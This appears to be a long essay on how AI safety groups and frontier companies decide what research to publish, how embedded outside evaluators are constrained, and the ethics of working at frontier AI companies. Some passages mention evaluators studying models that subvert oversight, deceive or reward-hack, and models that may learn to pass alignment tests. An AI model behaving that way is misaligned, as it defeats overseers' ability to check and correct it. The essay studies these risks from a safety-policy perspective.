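In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and it could not tell what else those concepts might be used for. MIRI (2018) considered that its results might turn out like interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in a calculation to show how large the error could be, but does not make the calculation faster. In that case, the best policy would be to spread the results as widely as possible. They might instead turn out like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but which the people who developed machine learning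 relied on heavily. A theory of alignment might open up new capabilities research in the same way, perhaps five or ten years later, so MIRI wanted to be able to wait a long time before releasing anything. It thought this mattered less if AGI was already close, because its ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities.

MIRI's other main reason for the new policy was that its researchers tended to avoid lines of thought they knew might help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and worry about its danger only when somebody proposed making it public.

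MIRI expected this policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money, get useful criticism and work with outsiders who studied the same problems. It thought most of its unfinished ideas were of little use to others anyway, and compared them to Michael Faraday's journals, which physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the subject into a few equations.

No such equations followed. In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, the main ones the policy covered, and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. By early 2024 it was putting public communication and policy work ahead of technical research. This failure is a poor test of secrecy, since ambitious theoretical research often fails when it is done openly too. Secrecy also makes the failure hard to learn from, because outsiders can't tell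 whether a critical reader would have spotted the trouble earlier. If the research never produced the powerful theory MIRI hoped for, the secrecy probably didn't prevent much harm.

Conjecture adopted a more detailed policy in 2022. It was worried about information that would bring AGI closer and expected some of its own alignment projects to produce it, so staff labelled every project secret, private or public. They could share secret projects only with specific individuals, private ones with a loosely defined group, and public ones with anybody, at their discretion.

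Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* applied a "need to know" rule to secret projects. People working on a secret project could say so but reveal nothing more about it, and ideally nobody else would know how many such projects existed. Staff were not supposed to volunteer that they were keeping secrets, but if asked directly, they were to acknowledge the policy and explain the reasons for it.

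Project leads and a coordinator decided what was dangerous, guided only by a short list of topics presumed hazardous. One reader complained that the document explained how to handle hazardous information but said little about how to recognise it. This gap matters because even a careful procedure doesn't protect an insight that the project lead has mistakenly labelled public. Little is publicly known about how well the policy worked.

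### What the companies hold back

OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it released its Charter in April 2018. In the Charter, it said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter contained no test for deciding whether to publish a particular result.

The first prominent case was in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use them to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave selected universities access to the larger versions and watched for misuse.

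By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version half its size. These results did not make the model look very dangerous, and many people had mocked the original decision as a publicity stunt. But nobody could have known the results in February, and the delay gave researchers time to get them.

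By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a co-founder of Conjecture, trained a model of the same size and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, about six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay, two graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

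The staged release of GPT-2 was meant to prevent misuse, and it could not have lengthened timelines much. OpenAI published the paper on the first day, and it contained the finding a rival would most want to know, that a larger model trained on more internet text could do many tasks nobody had trained it to do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety.

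In a statement of its views on AI safety the same month, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It began releasing it to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

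Anthropic still publishes a lot of alignment and interpretability research but keeps its training methods private. It now openly gives commercial reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The part of the 2023 statement about demonstrations is harder to reconcile with the company's current practice, since it sells some of the most capable models in the world and competitors can see what its unpublished methods achieve.

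Google DeepMind used to publish more freely than either company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Researchers said the company was reluctant to release anything that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, though a person close to the company denied that it suppressed security research.

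An embargo slows rivals by the same amount whether it is meant to protect safety or profit, but the motive affects which papers are held back. A reviewer worried about speeding up AI development would publish evidence that Gemini is unsafe and withhold a cheaper way to train it, while a reviewer worried about market share might withhold both.

### Deciding result by result

In 2023, interpretability researchers argued about whether they needed their own publishing rule. The Stanford group's H3 design, which drew on the discovery of induction heads, had alarmed some of them, and this was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no single answer fits the whole field. They advised showing risky results to a few trusted people first, but to apply this advice, each author has to compare how easily a finding advances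 alignment with how much it could advance capabilities.

Publishing lets other researchers build on a result and correct it, and newcomers can join a field only if they can read about it. But a finding about how networks work often suggests ways to improve them. Understanding the parts better also may not make the finished system safe. One participant pointed out that somebody could build an AGI out of well-understood components and still not understand the AGI.

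Another participant thought interpretability deserved no special caution. In their view, it is reasonable to hold back a particular result if a researcher strongly suspects it would advance capabilities, as physicists did with the measurements on carbon. But this applies equally to any other kind of research, and a researcher with no specific suspicion should publish. This seems right for most papers, although it relies on researchers to recognize when a result is likely to advance capabilities.

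In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with helping capabilities before, but that to Chan's knowledge no such advance had contributed to a leading model. Chan thought this was because most clever changes to a network's structure stop helping as models grow. Chan still did not think it safe to publish everything, since a single advance that kept helping could have a very large effect.

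METR, then called ARC Evals, faced a similar choice about its own research in 2023. It had been studying whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. This required building software that got the most out of a model, and the same software could help others build more capable agents. Its founder, Beth Barnes, discussed this in *Managing risks of our own work*, which she posted that August to accompany the group's results. METR decided that better public understanding of dangerous capabilities was worth the risk, and published while holding back some details. It later became more open. In December 2023 it offered the public a bounty for difficult tasks to test agents on, and in March 2024 it released resources for testing how well models can act on their own.

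### What outside evaluators may publish

Frontier companies have begun to show outsiders some of what they keep from the public. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, the company can require extensive redactions.

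Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

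METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It is valuable for outside readers to learn of this disagreement, but they have to take METR's word for much of the basis for its view.

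OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

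Two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the advice on interpretability, is Apollo's chief executive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects what OpenAI and the assessors announced about all four projects.

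| Evaluator | What it examines | Who may redact or delay, and what else it cannot publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic may redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; employees' remarks need confirmation |
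| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay; the findings are mainly for its own researchers |

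The rule about employees' remarks could restrict important findings. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo Research that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed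 for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce faces a larger restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released models. If the internal model behaves worse, the public won't learn that from Transluce's report. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about redactions there. It has editorial control, accepts no payment for the work, and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined.

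These rights to describe what is missing are the best feature of the agreements. A company can still hide the evidence, but it loses some credibility by doing so. Companies can also use redaction rights sparingly. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft, and METR left its conclusions unchanged. It is too early to tell from the four pilots, which have barely begun, how OpenAI will use its rights when a finding is seriously damaging.

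### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy's decision not to release his copy of GPT-2 made little difference, because the Brown graduates released theirs. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences, who is also the most likely to be wrong.

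Suppose ten groups independently make the same discovery, releasing it would do harm, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group releases it.

Real groups' errors are correlated, because safety researchers read the same forums and often trained under the same people. If all ten groups always reached the same judgment, the chance of a release would be 10%, compared with 65% if they judged independently. If they shared one judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be halfway between, or about 38%. In all three cases, an average of one group makes the mistake. Correlation makes a release less likely but raises the chance that all ten groups make the same error at once.

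Review helps more when the reviewer's errors are independent of the group's. Suppose ten groups decide independently whether to release a result, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken release is 65%. If each group also needs the agreement of an outside reviewer who is wrong equally often, but whose errors are independent of everyone else's, each group's chance of a mistaken release falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one across the ten falls to just under 10%. A reviewer who shares all the group's blind spots does not reduce this risk. An author should therefore look for a competent reviewer who thinks differently, which usually means someone other than a close colleague. A company's internal review is weak for the same reason, since everyone on the panel has the same employer and the same interest in the result.

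Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. If a harmless and useful result needs the consent of all ten groups, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that it won't be published. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should try to act as the whole group would, by talking first and then following something like a majority vote. If a harmful release could go ahead only when at least six of the ten groups were wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance of such a release would be about 1 in 7,000.

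That works only if the groups know who else has had the idea, which they often don't, and can discuss the secret without spreading it. Even so, asking two or three well-chosen people is much better than asking nobody, and it takes little effort. Conjecture's coordinator was a small step toward such consultation, as were the talks that changed Leahy's mind.

### Between publishing and secrecy

Groups that want neither full publication nor permanent secrecy can delay publishing a result, publish part of it, share it with named groups, or let a trusted intermediary report on it. These options suit different kinds of information.

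Delaying publication works best when something useful will happen in the meantime. OpenAI can fix a fault before Apollo Research describes it, and the universities could study GPT-2 before everyone had it. A general insight into how to build AGI has no fault to fix, so a six-month embargo only postpones the problem. MIRI also recognised that delay gives other people less time to build on the result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

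How well partial release works depends on whether the dangerous part can be separated from the part readers need. METR could describe what agents did in its 2023 tests without releasing everything it had used to get them to do it. OpenAI could withhold GPT-2's parameters, but once it had published the main idea, other developers only needed money to reproduce the model. In the Anthropic assessment, the two parts were nearly the same, because a competitor would want the evidence about what makes AI research faster. Redacting that evidence kept it from competitors but also removed most of what a reader would need to check the conclusion.

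Sharing with named groups is better suited to alignment methods, because the recipients can use them. MIRI left open the option of sharing findings with other closed safety groups, and Conjecture's "private" label served much the same purpose. Recipients can also review a result before anyone decides whether to release it more widely. But each of them might leak it. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of leaking a result, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%, so the group has to be small or very reliable.

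A trusted intermediary can see information that companies would never show one another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval for what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. An intermediary can also check a company's redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it saw drafts with and without the redactions and commented on Anthropic's choices. Review by an intermediary is a good way to tell the public whether a company's models are dangerous, but it doesn't give other developers a safety method they could use.

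It also requires the public to trust the intermediary's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on that judgment. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop while the evidence stays hidden, because researchers need to see it to argue about what it means.

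The argument for publishing is very strong for evidence that would help competitors little, such as records of a model deceiving its users, and companies have no good safety reason to withhold most of it. The argument is weaker for details of how a company trains its models, because publishing them could speed up the whole field. For those details, the best option may be an intermediary that can report what it was forbidden to publish, even though readers can't check its work.

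## Does it matter morally if someone else would do the work anyway?

Researchers sometimes defend taking a job that advances AI capabilities by arguing that the company would otherwise hire someone else. This is usually only partly true, so the harm from taking the job is smaller than it looks but seldom zero. Some philosophers also think it can be wrong to do harmful work even when refusing would change nothing.

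### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist doesn't much like them either, but says the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will probably push the research further. The older chemist is offering George the job partly to keep this rival out.

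Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall. By that standard George should obviously accept, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent, including his rival's work, as for what he does himself. Williams calls this "negative responsibility" and objects that it leaves out people's special responsibility for their own actions. Opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments on which George has built his life. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside because someone else's plans have changed which act has the best outcome, and Williams regards this as an attack on George's integrity.

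Williams doesn't think personal convictions should always decide what someone does. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will release nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other. Williams suspects Jim should do it, though not for purely utilitarian reasons. The argument from integrity also applies only to people who object to the work, such as a researcher who fears that AGI will kill everyone. And Williams admits that his story arbitrarily limits George's choices, whereas most people who could work at a frontier company have other good offers.

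In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines the same excuse but judges acts by their consequences. He first answers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if 1,000 researchers together bring AGI a year closer, each one's share is almost nine hours.

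That does not answer the scientist who says that someone else would do all of the same work, so Glover looks for side effects. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. Refusing on principle may slightly change what colleagues find acceptable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job to work slowly would require constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life.

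Williams had already argued that side effects would not justify George's refusal on utilitarian grounds. If taking the job is best, a utilitarian should regard George's guilt as irrational, and George is too obscure to set an example. Glover is more hopeful that side effects can justify refusing, but admits that they won't always. For an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, they may favour taking the job.

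### How replaceable is a researcher?

The replaceability argument starts from the sound principle that the effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what happens if they don't. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have performed some of them, the first has saved fewer than 100 extra lives.

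The difference you make by doing work that someone else would otherwise do isn't necessarily close to zero. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested otherwise, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog criticised William MacAskill, one of the organisation's founders, for not counting the harm done in finance as a reason to choose another career. 80,000 Hours apologised in 2015 for oversimplifying, partly because the argument may also have put people off good jobs.

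Suppose a frontier company offers a job to a researcher who would do 100 units of capabilities work a year, and the runner-up would do 90. If the runner-up would leave the field if not hired, the researcher adds only 10 units by accepting. But the runner-up may find another job in AI, perhaps displacing someone else, who then also looks for another job. The total effect depends on how many jobs the field gains when one more qualified person wants to work in it.

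80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains why the answer normally lies between zero and one. An extra applicant pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other applicants go into different work. If D is how strongly employers respond to a change in pay and S is how strongly applicants do, the average number of jobs added is

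D / (D + S).

If employers and other workers respond equally strongly, an extra applicant adds half a job on average. Most employers won't notice one more applicant, but occasionally one will be close to hiring another person, and the extra applicant will tip the decision.

If everyone who might be pushed out would do 90 units of work, the results are:

| Jobs added by one more applicant | Work lost from people pushed out | Net capabilities work added |
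|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 91 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The researcher's advantage over the runner-up makes little difference here unless the number of jobs is nearly fixed. With half a job added, the net effect is 55 units, compared with 50 if the two were equally good.

The number of jobs is nearly fixed in some professions, such as medicine in countries that limit training places. At the other extreme, some employers hire everyone who meets a high standard and still can't find enough people. Kuhn calls this "threshold hiring" in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. One more good applicant to such an employer adds close to one job. Economists have little evidence on where most industries fall between these extremes.

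If the number of jobs can change, George may not reduce weapons research by taking the job. Suppose he would do 50 units of weapons research a year and his rival would do 120. If George takes the job and the rival gives up weapons research, the total falls by 70. But if the rival has a 60% chance of finding other weapons work that nobody else would have done, the expected total is 50 + 0.6 × 120 = 122, slightly more than the 120 if George had refused. The older chemist's argument works only if keeping the rival out of this laboratory probably keeps him out of weapons research.

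80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives several reasons to think that replaceability is a weak excuse at AI companies. A person who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful, whereas Williams made George the less productive candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talented people, so another good applicant increases the amount of work they do. 80,000 Hours also thinks the full effects are usually too hard to model for replaceability to be an important factor. It sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if the work would happen anyway.

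The point about hiring is the most persuasive, though it rests on evidence from 2023 and 2024. Companies now give a lot of research to AI agents. This could make each extra researcher more valuable, because one person can direct more work, or it could make each one less necessary. The effects are hard to model, which is a good reason not to assume either that the harm is only 10 units or that it is the full 100.

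Replaceability also applies to good work. A safety researcher who discounts the harm of speeding up capabilities because others would have done it anyway should also ask whether others would have done the safety work. The safety work may be harder to replace, since far more people want to build AI than to make it safe. But this has to be shown for the particular job, because a safety post with hundreds of strong applicants may be easier to fill than a specialised engineering one.

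### Consequences, complicity and shared policies

Even a good estimate of replaceability doesn't settle whether to take a job, because people disagree about what else matters. Carlsmith discusses several views of this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

On the consequentialist view, only results count. Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. An employee of a company that does more harm than good should therefore expect to do the same, unless their own work pushes strongly enough in another direction. For example, a safety researcher might do one unit of harm by making a harmful company more successful but prevent three units through their research, so the job would do more good than harm. Carlsmith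 warns that people need to examine each case separately and allow for their own biases.

The replaceability argument also applies to whole companies. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Part of his reason is that he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He points out that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be doing safety work at nonprofits or in government, the world without Anthropic looks better.

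Other people think some acts are wrong whatever anyone else does. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them a moment later. On this view, complicity (taking part in a wrong) matters in itself. Glover calls a similar idea the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come to rule the world, but not with his help.

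Glover objects that people who follow this principle may protect their own moral purity in ways that leave other people worse off. He retells a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back in. Glover admires people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but thinks they can still make the wrong decision.

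Deciding where complicity starts is a harder problem for the complicity view. Making training more efficient helps build the dangerous system. A researcher who tests that system for deception is trying to prevent the danger, but may also help the company sell the system. The company's accountants, cleaners and customers all contribute something too. People who take complicity seriously need to say how close to the harm is too close, and they can reasonably put a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher on different sides of that line.

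Carlsmith takes the moral objection seriously. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there, morally as well as practically. One reader replied that his post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another thought he had simply weighed the objections differently. His intuition is weak evidence by itself, since he knows these researchers and was about to join them.

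On the policy view, a person considers what they would want everyone who reasons the same way to do. Suppose companies have 100 research jobs and 120 qualified people want them. If one person refuses, the companies can still fill every job from the other 119. But if 50 people refuse for the same reason, only 70 remain and 30 jobs stay empty, even though each of the 50 could truthfully have said that someone else would take the job if they alone refused.

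Some decision theorists think that people should take such correlations into account. People who reason in much the same way are likely to reach the same conclusion, even though one person's choice doesn't cause the others'. Someone deciding whether to refuse can then treat the decision as settling what the whole group does. But if only 15 people reason alike and all of them refuse, the remaining 105 applicants will still fill every job.

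Glover was sceptical of an older version of this idea, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The question "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" has an alarming answer, but adding "when an equally good scientist would otherwise do it" removes the alarm and brings back the original excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Yet ignoring what other people will really do can be disastrous, as when a country disarms and its enemies do not. Counting only people whose reasoning really is similar avoids some of this difficulty, because it gives a reason for including some people and leaving out others, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

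Carlsmith uses the same distinction when he considers whether Anthropic should shut down. The AI race may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced. Carlsmith does not think this requires Anthropic to stop, even if it would want every company to stop, because some developers say they will race ahead regardless. Their choices are not correlated with Anthropic's in the relevant way, so Anthropic cannot assume that its own decision also settles theirs. He adds that some decision theories might imply that Anthropic should act on the policy these developers would adopt if they had better values, but he finds this less natural.

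This reply works well for a company but less well for an individual safety researcher. Many safety researchers read the same arguments, know one another and face similar offers, so their choices may be closely correlated. Carlsmith acknowledges a related worry, that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is mostly accepting the downside of adding to the problem.

The policy view doesn't necessarily favour refusing, either. If every worried researcher refused every job at a frontier company, the companies would build AGI with no one on staff who shared the worry. A policy of taking safety jobs and refusing capabilities jobs avoids this, but it is hard to apply to work that advances both safety and capabilities.

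### Can one person's restraint buy time?

Nate Soares thinks researchers can help by holding back even if nobody follows their example. In Bensinger's paraphrase, one person acting alone can lengthen timelines "by choosing not to personally shorten them". Soares says the same about companies. His argument doesn't depend on correlated choices or an agreement, because developers who would race anyway do not cancel the effect of one who stops.

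Suppose a researcher's work would bring AGI ten days closer, and that the delay from refusing is proportional to the work lost. On the earlier figures, if one more applicant adds half a job, refusing removes 55 of the researcher's 100 units of work and delays AGI by five and a half days. If the number of jobs is fixed, refusing delays it by one day. There is no delay only if others fully make up for the lost work. Soares is right that restraint needs no coordination to have some effect, but the effect of one person's refusal may be very small.

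A leading company could delay AGI much longer by stopping. In the earlier example, one company would build AGI in 60 months and its nearest rival in 66. If the leader stopped, AGI would arrive up to six months later, even without an agreement between the companies. The delay could be shorter, because the leader's staff, investors and computer chips might go to its rivals. The rival would also be the first to build AGI, which matters if it is less careful.

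Soares gives little weight to that last problem because he thinks none of the leading companies is close to careful enough. Carlsmith sees more value in having a relatively careful company at the front. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, though he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or published alignment research. He and Soares could agree on how much time a company would gain by stopping but still disagree on whether it should stop.

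### Doing harm now to do more good later

Some people accept that a capabilities job would do a little harm, but hope to use the skills and contacts they gain to do much more good afterwards. In its article on frontier companies, 80,000 Hours cautiously allows this. It worries that people can use such reasoning to justify unethical acts, and recommends trying hard to gain the same experience elsewhere. But it thinks a ban on ever doing harm as part of a plan to do more good would be too dogmatic.

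80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* is stricter about jobs that directly cause significant harm, and advises against them in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem larger than the harm. Such a job can damage the reputation of a whole movement, weaken a person's character and make the work more acceptable to people with no plan to do good. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only about 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so someone who judges actions only by their results should allow for the possibility of being wrong about morality.

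The article does allow exceptions, such as Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the Nazis but used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers and kept production deliberately inefficient. For less extreme cases, 80,000 Hours suggests that benefits about 100 times as large as the harm might outweigh other moral objections, though people's thresholds range from about 10 times to more than 1,000. If the ratio is lower, it recommends asking whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

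Capabilities work may pass the test about means, since the extra danger is a side effect. It does badly on consent, because nobody has asked most people whether they accept the risk. The article's stricter advice would therefore rule out many capabilities jobs, unless the harm is small enough for the more permissive advice to apply.

A small share of an enormous harm can still be a serious harm. About eight billion people are alive, so raising the chance of human extinction by one in a billion causes about eight deaths in expectation. Few people would call a job that killed eight people mildly harmful. Lowering the chance by the same amount saves eight lives in expectation, so the calculation can also support a plan to do good later, but only if the benefit is large and likely.

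The benefit depends on whether the person ever changes jobs. Suppose someone does three years of capabilities work, causing one unit of harm a year, and then plans to spend ten years on safety. The experience makes the later work more valuable by one unit a year, for a total benefit of 10. If the person stays in capabilities instead, they do another 10 units of harm. If p is the chance of changing jobs, the expected result is

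10p − 10(1 − p) − 3 = 20p − 13.

The plan does more good than harm only if that chance is above 65%.

People who make such plans are badly placed to estimate the chance that they will change jobs, because they get the salary and status at once, while the good they intend to do is years away. 80,000 Hours advises special caution when someone stands to gain personally from causing harm, and points out that when a plan looks unusually beneficial, its benefits are likely to be overestimated. Someone who puts the chance at 90% will expect the plan to do 5 units of good, but if the chance is really 50%, the expected result is 3 units of harm.

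## What are the arguments for and against working at a frontier company?

A safety researcher at a frontier company can study models that few outsiders see, and can hand a method to the people who would use it. The same job may help the company build dangerous systems sooner, and may change what the researcher believes about the danger. The case for joining is fairly good for jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe and poor for most others. People who are equally afraid of AI still disagree, mainly about whether anyone can stop the race to build it and whether it matters who wins.

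### Access, a voice and experience

Employees can get stronger models, more computing power, better tools for experiments and colleagues who know the systems well. 80,000 Hours thinks these advantages often make safety work more effective than it would be elsewhere. It recommends alignment and interpretability research, security work to stop people stealing a model's parameters, and designing a company's rules for releasing models. It thinks these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that makes the overall situation worse, because they address particular dangers.

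Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has advised several software engineers about joining frontier companies and always tells them not to. In June 2025 he acknowledged that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had produced landmark safety research. But the companies put vastly more effort into making AI powerful, and will use any safety result that helps with that. They may also forbid researchers who leave from taking important discoveries with them. The argument for joining a company to get access is probably a little weaker now that METR and others work inside Anthropic and OpenAI without being employees, though only a handful of people have such arrangements.

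Employees may also influence what the company does. Expert 10 in the anonymous 80,000 Hours collection calls them part of an organisation's "conscience", and wants them to ask for the reasons behind decisions and speak up when they are uncomfortable. Expert 10 says they should still spend at least 95% of their working time on doing the job well, because criticism from a high performer counts for much more. This is sensible advice for a safety researcher, but an engineer who builds models has to be good at advancing capabilities before anyone will listen.

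Rogero thinks attempts to steer companies from inside have already failed. An employee would have to reach an influential position, keep their own views, push the company against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI left instead. Rogero also doubts that staff could warn the public in time. Companies show their most sensitive work to senior people, and an employee who raises the alarm will probably lose access, so staff may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late. Even 80,000 Hours says influence over a company's culture should be a bonus, not a main reason to join.

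Career capital is a better reason to work at a frontier company for people near the start of their careers. Expert 1 thinks the skills a junior engineer gains probably do more good than the engineer's work does harm, even on many views in which capabilities work is fairly harmful. Expert 1 is much more worried about some senior jobs, such as raising money or generating excitement about new models. These jobs can speed up capabilities a great deal and teach little that a safety organisation needs.

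Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities job to lobby colleagues about catastrophic risk only if the job is very senior. The apparent disagreement with the other expert about seniority arises because they are discussing different reasons for joining. A junior employee can learn a lot but change very little, while a senior one may be able to change company policy but needs the training less.

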